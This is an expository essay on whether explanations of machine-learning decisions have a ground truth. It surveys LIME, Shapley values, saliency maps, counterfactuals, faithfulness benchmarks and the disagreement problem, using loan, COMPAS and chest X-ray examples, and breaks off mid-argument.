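# Whether explanations of machine-learning decisions can have a ground truth

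## What an explanation of a model's decision is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research and tools that aim to show people why a machine-learning model produced an output. The aim is older than the name, since MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a large component for explaining itself (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Explanation became pressing once lenders and hospitals adopted models that nobody can read line by line. Researchers now have many methods for explaining what such a model did in a given case, but the explanations often conflict, which researchers call the disagreement problem.

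To tell which of two conflicting explanations of a decision is right, we need a ground truth, meaning an independent reference answer to check them against. Researchers disagree about whether explanations have a ground truth and where to look for one.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's only rule is to refuse applicants who have a low income or high debt. One applicant has both, and the lender refuses them.

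In machine learning, this rule is called a model, a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. The separate pieces of information in the input are called features, and here there are two, whether income is low and whether debt is high. The output is called a prediction, even when it is really a decision. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, with income first, the rule returns "refuse" for (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "accept" for (0, 0). The refused applicant is (1, 1).

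Anyone who has seen the rule knows everything about how it treats this person. It is still not obvious what to tell the person, because either of the two facts alone was enough for a refusal.

Most models in use are not as easy to read. A computer trains them by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit past data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network with 6,963,081 parameters that reads chest X-rays. Medical research guidelines ask authors to list the variables in a model and report the coefficient of each, and the paper concludes that deep learning is incompatible with that kind of openness. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a person could see all of them and still not know why the model produced a particular output.

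A model can be a black box because it is too complex for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Sokol and Flach (2021) take up this distinction from earlier work in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. The lender's rule is simple enough for a child to apply, but it is a black box to the applicant because the lender keeps it secret.

### Kinds of explanation

The lender's rule is an interpretable model, because people can read the rule and it serves as its own explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". When people cannot read a model directly, they usually rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact.

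Feature attribution, the most common kind of explanation, gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The crudest way to get this number is to remove that part and measure how much the output drops. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write this as *f(x)* − *f(x* \ *S)*, where *x* \ *S* is the input with the part *S* altered or taken out.

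Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts of it, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture. It runs the model being explained on every copy and records the outputs. Then it fits a simple model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts of the input, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. LIME gives the weights in that sum as its explanation.

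Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. It got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

LIME produces a local approximation of the model, which at best is accurate near the case being explained and may be inaccurate everywhere else. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a layperson who takes it for an account of how the model works may be badly misled.

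Shapley values come from game theory, which uses them to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. In XAI the players are the features. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how much the output moves when feature *i* arrives. The movement depends on what the model already had, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

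Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any set of features without *i*, and *f(S)* is the output when the model has only the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is what *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the features before *i*, (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and |*F*|! orders in total. With two features, *i* comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so each case gets a weight of one half.

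Few models can run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what *f(S)* means. Lundberg and Lee, whose method SHAP popularized Shapley values in this field, define it as the model's average output given the known features. If the model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

They also proved that only one attribution of this additive kind has all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when its contribution to the model rises. This uniqueness is not enough to establish a ground truth for explanations, because it holds only for a given way of representing absent features. A different representation can produce different numbers, which are then the only ones with the three properties under that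 representation. The number of sets *S* also doubles with every added feature, so programs usually estimate the sum from samples, and Martens and colleagues note that two runs on the same credit decision can identify different "important" features.

For pictures, an attribution is usually a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the areas that matter most to the output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed these maps from gradients, which measure how much a very small change in each pixel would change the score for a class.

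A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ, rather than what each part of the input contributed. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got one with an income of £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the input closest to the real one that produces a different output. Wachter and colleagues chose not to fix a single definition of "closest". They thought it was often better to give people several counterfactuals, taking into account what the person can change.

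These methods all work from outside the model, or nearly so, while others examine its internal parts. A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts and connections said to produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, describes it as a subgraph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as three runs of the model. The first run uses a normal input, and the second uses a deliberately altered one. The third uses the normal input again, but with one component's value replaced by its value from the altered run. If the output changes, that component plays a part in the behaviour.

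Finally, a language model can explain its answers in words. It may write a justification after answering, or it may write out its reasoning before answering, which is known as chain of thought. No separate method is needed because the model writes the explanation itself, but the explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even models trained to reason at length do not always write down what led to their answers.

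It would help if the field agreed on what all these things are meant to be explanations *of*. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, went through 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. (A language model did the reading. Its answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 25, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.)

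### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is easily confused with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the two should be kept apart. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

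Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that testing whether explanations help people does not establish whether they describe the model accurately. Imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for an answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions. Yet every highlight would be false as a description of the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly counts utility, the help an explanation gives someone towards a goal, as a third quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

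An explanation labeled "interpretable" may still be unfaithful. Some researchers treated a language model's attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that claims of inherent interpretability need testing like any other claim. They also doubted that any explanation simpler than the model could be perfectly faithful, since simplifying loses information, and proposed measuring faithfulness by degree.

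### Four candidates for a ground truth

Measuring an explanation's faithfulness presupposes that the explanation should be compared with the model. In practice, people have used at least four different references for the comparison, sometimes without saying which.

An explanation of a model's decision can describe the process that generated the data, such as whatever makes some borrowers default or some lungs cloud over. It can also describe the model's own behaviour. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly separate the two and choose the model's behaviour, so an explanation is right if it names the features that influenced the output, even if the model should not have used them. Martens and colleagues observe that in the credit case, "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The lender's rule fully answers the first question but may have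 little bearing on the second if the lender set the low-income threshold badly. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms: an explanation can be fully valid of a model that is wrong about the world.

Human annotations are a third reference. Researchers ask people to mark the words or image regions that justify an answer, then score a method by how well it matches the marks. Sun treats such agreement as a stand-in for plausibility, which seems right, because the annotators are reporting what *they* would go by. Another reference is the reasons an institution accepts. A bank's compliance department or a regulator has its own standard for an adequate reason for refusal, and a reason can meet that standard without being faithful. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it.

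Chest X-rays show how far the data, the model and the annotators can diverge. In the data that Zech and colleagues collected, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Predicting the label from the hospital alone therefore scored 0.861, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both institutions scored 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

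A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images. One of its clues was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the picture, to mark left or right. To see whether pneumonia detectors use such clues, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the detector scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the detector learned to recognize the hospital at the expense of the disease, so its score rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

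This links the detector's output to the hospital, but not specifically to the token. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides that more specific evidence for models that detect COVID-19. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and left the lungs unchanged. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The marker was not the only influence, since saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs as well, but the researchers attributed only a minority of the models' performance to real signs of disease.

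Suppose a patient has tested positive in the laboratory but has lungs that look clear on the film. The data DeGrave and colleagues used could well include such a film, because some of their positive labels came from laboratory tests alone. Suppose also that the model flags the film because of the metal marker in the corner. If the reference is the process behind the data, the explanation for the label is an infection that left no trace in the picture. If the reference is the model's behaviour, the explanation is the marker. A radiologist asked to mark the evidence would mark nothing. A saliency map that highlights the marker is therefore correct as an account of the model's behaviour but wrong by the other two standards.

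The process behind the data is also partly a product of human choices. One of the COVID-19 datasets took its positive images from one source and its negative images from another, so the style of the marker was correlated with the disease within that dataset. The pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai was high partly because a case there was labelled positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) argues that all reference data result from many decisions about what to record and how to label it. This seems right about labels but less clearly right about the marker, which affected the model's output regardless of what anyone had decided to record.

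### Four views

Knowing which statements about a model are true does not determine which of them to give to a particular person. "Your income was low" and "your debt was high" are both true of the refused applicant, and both conditions are in the rule, so someone still has to choose what to put in the letter.

Some people think an explanation is correct when it matches what the model actually did, regardless of who reads it. Others think one decision can have several correct explanations, because more than one accurate account can fit the same model and case. A third group thinks an explanation can be correct only for a particular purpose, such as repairing the model or getting a loan next time. A fourth group sees explanations as social, exchanged between people who may dispute them, and acceptable partly because the person affected can answer back. These groups disagree about whether knowing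 what the model does is enough to determine the correct explanation and, if it isn't, what else could determine it.

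## The view that the model settles the correct explanation

Realists about explanations think that the model's behaviour makes an explanation true or false. They start from a difference between models and people. A trained model is a fixed function, so anyone with access to it can change one part of the input, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes. A loan officer cannot be tested this way, because an officer who assessed the same applicant with and without a debt would remember the first assessment during the second. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on chest X-rays and the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed, they were testing a causal claim about the model, which would be just as true if every radiologist found it implausible.

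Realism also accounts for explanations that match a model's outputs but are still wrong. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news outlet ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation that uses race can reproduce the predictions of a system that uses only age and criminal history. If COMPAS is such a system, telling a defendant that the prediction was due to race would be false, even though it would fit the outputs.

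COMPAS is a trade secret, so Rudin could say only that it may well not depend on race beyond those correlations. Someone with access could find out by looking at the inputs, or by changing the recorded race while keeping age and criminal history the same. Whether a system that never receives a person's race can still treat races unfairly is a separate question. The realist's main point is that the dispute about what COMPAS computes has an answer, even though the public cannot see it.

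### How to prove an explanation wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's "reasoning process", but they admit that nobody has a standard account of what that is or how to compare two of them. They therefore examined the tests researchers were already using and identified three assumptions behind them. Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Under the prediction assumption, a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar. Under the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others and each contributes independently. A heat map could then be faithful, and researchers can test it by erasing the parts it highlights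 and seeing whether the decision changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and the model assumption is doubtful even for the lender's rule. One program could check income first and another could check debt first, yet both would return the same decision for every possible applicant. Whether they "reason in the same way" depends on whether the phrase refers to the function or to the steps that compute it. Experiments on inputs can reveal only the function, so realists who care about the steps have to look inside the model, as circuits researchers do.

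These assumptions are more useful for refuting explanations than for confirming them, because one counterexample can refute a method, while proving it faithful would require checking an enormous number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples to every method, so they wanted to measure faithfulness by degree. A method could then be faithful enough for a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, or for a particular region of inputs, even if it fails elsewhere.

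In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that can reveal gross failures in an explanation method without a reference answer. They used a trained image network to make a saliency map for a picture. Then they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and made a new map at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map of what it had learned should have changed beyond recognition.

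Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. The networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

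Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank "baseline" input to the real one. After the researchers had randomized many of the network's layers, a person could still make out the bird in the method's map, even though the map's positive and negative values had lost their relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. Anyone judging by eye would have accepted a map that no longer described the network, mistaking plausibility for faithfulness.

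The test shows that an explanation can fail, but passing it proves little, because a method that printed the parameters as coloured dots would also pass. Failure can also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. One likely reason it failed earlier is that the outline of a lone object is hard to tell apart from the evidence for its label. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and it remains a good way to catch a method that ignores the model, though it doesn't establish what the right map would have been.

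### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the original would be unnecessary. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their case falls in that 10%.

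An interpretable model leaves no such gap. Rudin's example is a model with three rules, which the CORELS algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin thinks such similar performance is common when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

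The three-rule model is the best case for realism, since anyone can check whether its rules mention race. But the argument that explanations must be wrong seems too strong, because it applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A statement about one decision, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true while leaving out nearly everything else about the model.

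Like the lender's rule, the exact rule does not determine which part of it an explanation should cite. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences would get the same prediction based on his age alone or his record alone.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

For models that people cannot read, researchers can build an artificial case in which they know the answer. They generate data out of parts they control and train an ordinary model on it. As the reference they use the crudest kind of attribution, the drop in output after removing one part *S*<sub>j</sub> from a test input *x*:

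$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

Then they use an explanation method to score the same parts and compare its scores with the values of *g*. Suppose a network gives the correct bird species a score of 0.9, which drops to 0.4 without the beak and to 0.85 without the tail. The value of *g* is then 0.5 for the beak and 0.05 for the tail. A method that ranks the tail above the beak misdescribes how this network responds to removing parts of this picture.

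Removing a part from an image is difficult because the change may itself affect the output. If someone paints a grey square over a beak in a photograph, the output may fall because the network has never seen a bird with a grey square on its face. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this by drawing their own birds. Each cartoon bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and the available designs for these parts allow 2,592 combinations. They picked 50 combinations as species and produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images. In half of the training images they left out a random number of parts, and they counted every species that fitted the remaining parts as a correct answer. The network had therefore already seen birds without beaks during training.

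Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method, scoring how well each ranked the parts by importance. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means no relation to the true ranking. The best combination reached 0.79. Integrated gradients scored 0.67 on one standard network and 0.59 on another, even though it identified well which parts mattered. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions by pointing to similar patches in training images, scored 0.24, so it tended to reverse the true order. Scores also depended on the network. Grad-CAM, another method for making saliency maps, scored 0.75 on one and 0.55 on another.

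Hesse and colleagues rightly put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when they describe their reference scores. The output does fall by 0.5 without the beak, but calling 0.5 the beak's *importance* assumes that the network handles each part separately, which they acknowledge need not be true. For example, if either of two parts is enough for the answer, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero.

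In 2026 Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design beyond colour pictures. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre, for up to 1,251 points. To find the importance of the wings in a time series, they removed the wings from the picture, traced the new outline and ran the model on the new series. For tables, they used rows of three numbers between 0 and 1 and a formula that assigned each row to one of two classes.

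The models varied in quality. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the table model scored 0.98, the silhouette model 0.89 and the time-series model 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, because they derived the reference from what each model did. A realist should agree, since a bad model also relies on some things and not others.

They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. The table below gives the average similarity between each method's scores and the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE covers random parts of the input and records the output, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from samples, and the two versions of T-SHAP adapt SHAP to time series. LORE learns rules from cases near the one it explains.

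| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP (sliding window) | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No method came close to the reference on silhouettes or time series. KernelSHAP almost completely failed on time series, possibly because it treated each of the many points as a separate feature. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure of agreement, so even with an agreed reference, someone has to decide which mistakes matter. LIME came last on silhouettes by similarity, but first on a measure of whether a method scores relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.932 on that measure, where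 0.5 is chance. LIME rarely highlighted the background because it had divided the picture into regions beforehand, but it was poor at telling one part of the bird from another.

The gradient's high score of 0.980 on tables probably reflects how the researchers built the reference. There is no obvious way to remove a number from a row, so they lowered it by 0.01. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so the method and the reference measured nearly the same thing. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients instead compared each number with zero.

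The difference can be large. The formula behind the labels puts a row in the positive class if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

For the row (1, 0.5, 0.5), the sum on the left, used here as a stand-in for the network's output, is about 0.77, so the row is positive. Lowering the first number by one step barely changes the sum, because the sine curve is flat at its peak. By that measure, the first number gets about 1% of the total importance. If it is compared with zero instead, it gets about 65%. No row can be positive without a contribution from the first number, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.375. Both percentages are correct about the formula, but a method that accurately reports one will score poorly on a benchmark that uses the other as its reference.

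Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make this complaint more generally. They prove that many scores based on how the model responds to small changes around an input are best for whichever explanation method defines "small changes" the same way the score does. An earlier benchmark, *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), was more openly circular. It concluded that its reference explanations were correct partly because they closely resembled the output of LIME, one of the methods such references are supposed to test.

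### From artificial data to real models

A benchmark would be of little use if its results held only for cartoon birds. Checking directly whether they hold elsewhere is hard because a real model trained on natural data usually has no reference to compare against, which is why people built the benchmarks. The available indirect evidence is mixed.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the parameters of small networks by hand, so they knew exactly what each one computed. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. In one test, some features cancelled the effect of others, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. On the hand-built networks, integrated gradients and one version of LIME had almost the same error, 0.175 and 0.179. On the trained networks, the error of integrated gradients fell to 0.060 and LIME's rose to 0.253. Lee and colleagues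 suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves fewer places where the gradient is zero. The trained networks had also learned the rule imperfectly, so the reference explanations may have been slightly wrong for them. In either case, the methods' similar errors on hand-built networks did not predict their errors on trained ones.

Lee and colleagues found more stability in a language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of each explanation fell on that word. Deleting each word in turn scored 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669 and integrated gradients 0.040. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, every score fell below 0.08, but the five methods they tested stayed in the same order.

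Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed their results, but they also recommend testing methods on natural images. Another problem with natural data is that features tend to be correlated, as income and debt often are. In a small controlled study with known answers, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did.

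Failures seem to carry over better than successes. In one of the tests by Lee and colleagues, some features had no effect on the predicted class, so DeepLIFT should have given them scores of zero. Its average error was instead 62.9. The cause was a mistake in Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a correction at the wrong stage. Moving the correction to the right stage brought the error to zero. Everyone who had run DeepLIFT through Captum in the same way was exposed to this mistake and would have had no way of noticing it on real data.

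### What people would have pointed to

Human annotations, such as a radiologist's outline of the diseased part of a lung, can't replace artificial data as a test of faithfulness, because the radiologist doesn't know what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, they would not need one. An explanation should also be faithful when the model is wrong, and in those cases the annotations show only what the model should have used.

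Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and trained networks to name the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, DeepLIFT put 94% of its attribution inside the shape for one type of network. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the network learned to use the background. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 93%, and DeepLIFT's share inside the shape fell to 52%. A person asked to mark the evidence would have outlined the shape in both cases. Measured against those outlines, DeepLIFT appears to get much worse, even though its attribution fell because the network had changed.

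A method that always highlighted the shape would also have scored perfectly against the outlines, but its explanations would have been false because the network relied on the background. Rawal and colleagues object to fixed annotations because the reference stays the same whatever the model does. Annotations can still show that a model relies on the wrong part of an image, but only if the explanation is already known to be faithful.

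### The dispute over linear coefficients

A linear model seems to be one place where nobody should have to argue about the reference. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights, or coefficients, are there to read. Several benchmarks accordingly treat the coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal and colleagues think this is a mistake. They use a model with two features and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3:

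$$f(x)=\beta_0+0.7\,x_1+0.3\,x_2$$

Rawal and colleagues mainly object that the pair (0.7, 0.3) is the same for everybody, whereas an explanation of one person's result should depend on that person. They also object to the usual ways of scoring agreement, many of which compare only the order and signs of the numbers. Under those methods, an explanation would get the same score whether the model's coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01, although these are very different models. They are right about the scoring, but comparing the actual numbers, as Lee and colleagues do, easily fixes it. The objection to using one pair for everybody is more fundamental, and it leads Rawal and colleagues to propose a measure, AXE, that needs no reference answer.

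A realist can reply that the coefficients were the wrong fact to choose. A coefficient gives the change in output for each unit of change in a feature, and in a linear model that really is the same for everyone. To find out what a feature contributed to one person's result, replace its value with a baseline value *b*<sub>j</sub> and apply the removal formula:

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_j=b_j)=\beta_j\,(x_j-b_j)$$

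In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline, so it varies from person to person. Integrated gradients give the same number because the gradient is constant. Shapley values do too if the features are independent and the baseline is their average. Lee and colleagues built their reference explanations by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. All the methods they tested had errors close to zero on weighted sums, so methods can give similar results on these models even if their results differ on others.

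Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> is income and *x*<sub>2</sub> is savings, both on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, and a higher output makes a loan more likely. One refused applicant has an income of 0.1 and savings of 0.5. Compared with the average, income lowered the score by 0.28 and savings made no difference. Another has an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.1, so savings lowered the score by 0.12 and income made no difference. The coefficients are the same for both applicants, but the explanations differ, as Rawal and colleagues said they should.

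The reply works only once someone has chosen a baseline, and the model doesn't supply one. If the lender compares the second applicant with the strongest possible candidate, who scores 1 on both features, income lowered the score by 0.35 and savings by 0.27. Income is the bigger problem in this comparison, whereas savings were the whole problem in the comparison with an average applicant. Both statements are true, and anyone can check them against the model.

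## The view that one decision has several correct explanations

Pluralists think a decision can have more than one correct explanation, even when nobody disputes what the model did. The applicant with low savings is an example, since two comparisons gave two true accounts of the same refusal. Pluralists usually argue from the disagreement problem. If sound methods keep producing different explanations of the same decision, and nobody can find a mistake in any of them, perhaps there is no single right answer.

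### How often explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost none minded if the raw numbers differed, because LIME's weights and Shapley values are different kinds of quantity. They minded if the top features differed, or if the same features came in a different order or with opposite signs. One data scientist had seen the same bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

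Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *E*<sub>a</sub> and *E*<sub>b</sub> have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method's top three features are debt, income and age, in that order, and another's are income, debt and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, and signed rank agreement also requires the same position. The remaining two measures compare the order of a whole set of features. One is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and the other is the share of feature pairs that come in the same order in both explanations.

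Their four datasets were records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores, 1,000 German loan applications, news articles and photographs. By their count, they explained eight models, ranging from logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to large neural networks. They compared six explanation methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients. Those four were plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input) and Gradient × Input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value).

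For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, so they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods agreed better on which five features mattered most, but these data have only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. On the news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same ready-made regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

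Sampling error can't explain much of this. Krishna and colleagues drew enough samples for the explanations to converge, and on the COMPAS data they calculated the Shapley values exactly, from all 128 subsets of the seven features. They suspected that complex models make it harder to find the true explanation, so that different methods produce "differently false explanations".

In their results on the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other. This suggests instead that the pairs measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad estimate rates of change, while Gradient × Input and integrated gradients estimate contributions. These quantities differ even in a linear model, as the dispute over coefficients showed.

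Finally, the researchers showed 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods in their work, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, people judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose between conflicting explanations, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned how well the explanation fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

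When people choose between explanations by intuition, they favour plausibility over faithfulness to the model. One participant doubted an explanation because it seemed unlikely that every feature had pushed the prediction in the same direction. That expectation may be sensible for defendants, but it is poor evidence about how a neural network behaves.

### Disagreement about a rule that anyone can read

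Explanations can conflict even when people understand the model. The lender's rule is easy to understand, since it refuses anyone with a low income or high debt, but explanations of its decisions still conflict.

The output *f* is 1 for a refusal, so the refused applicant, who has low income and high debt, has *f*(1, 1) = 1. Changing a fact's 1 to a 0 removes it. Removing low income gives *f*(0, 1) = 1, and removing high debt gives *f*(1, 0) = 1. Neither change alters the output, so removing one fact at a time gives both facts a score of zero.

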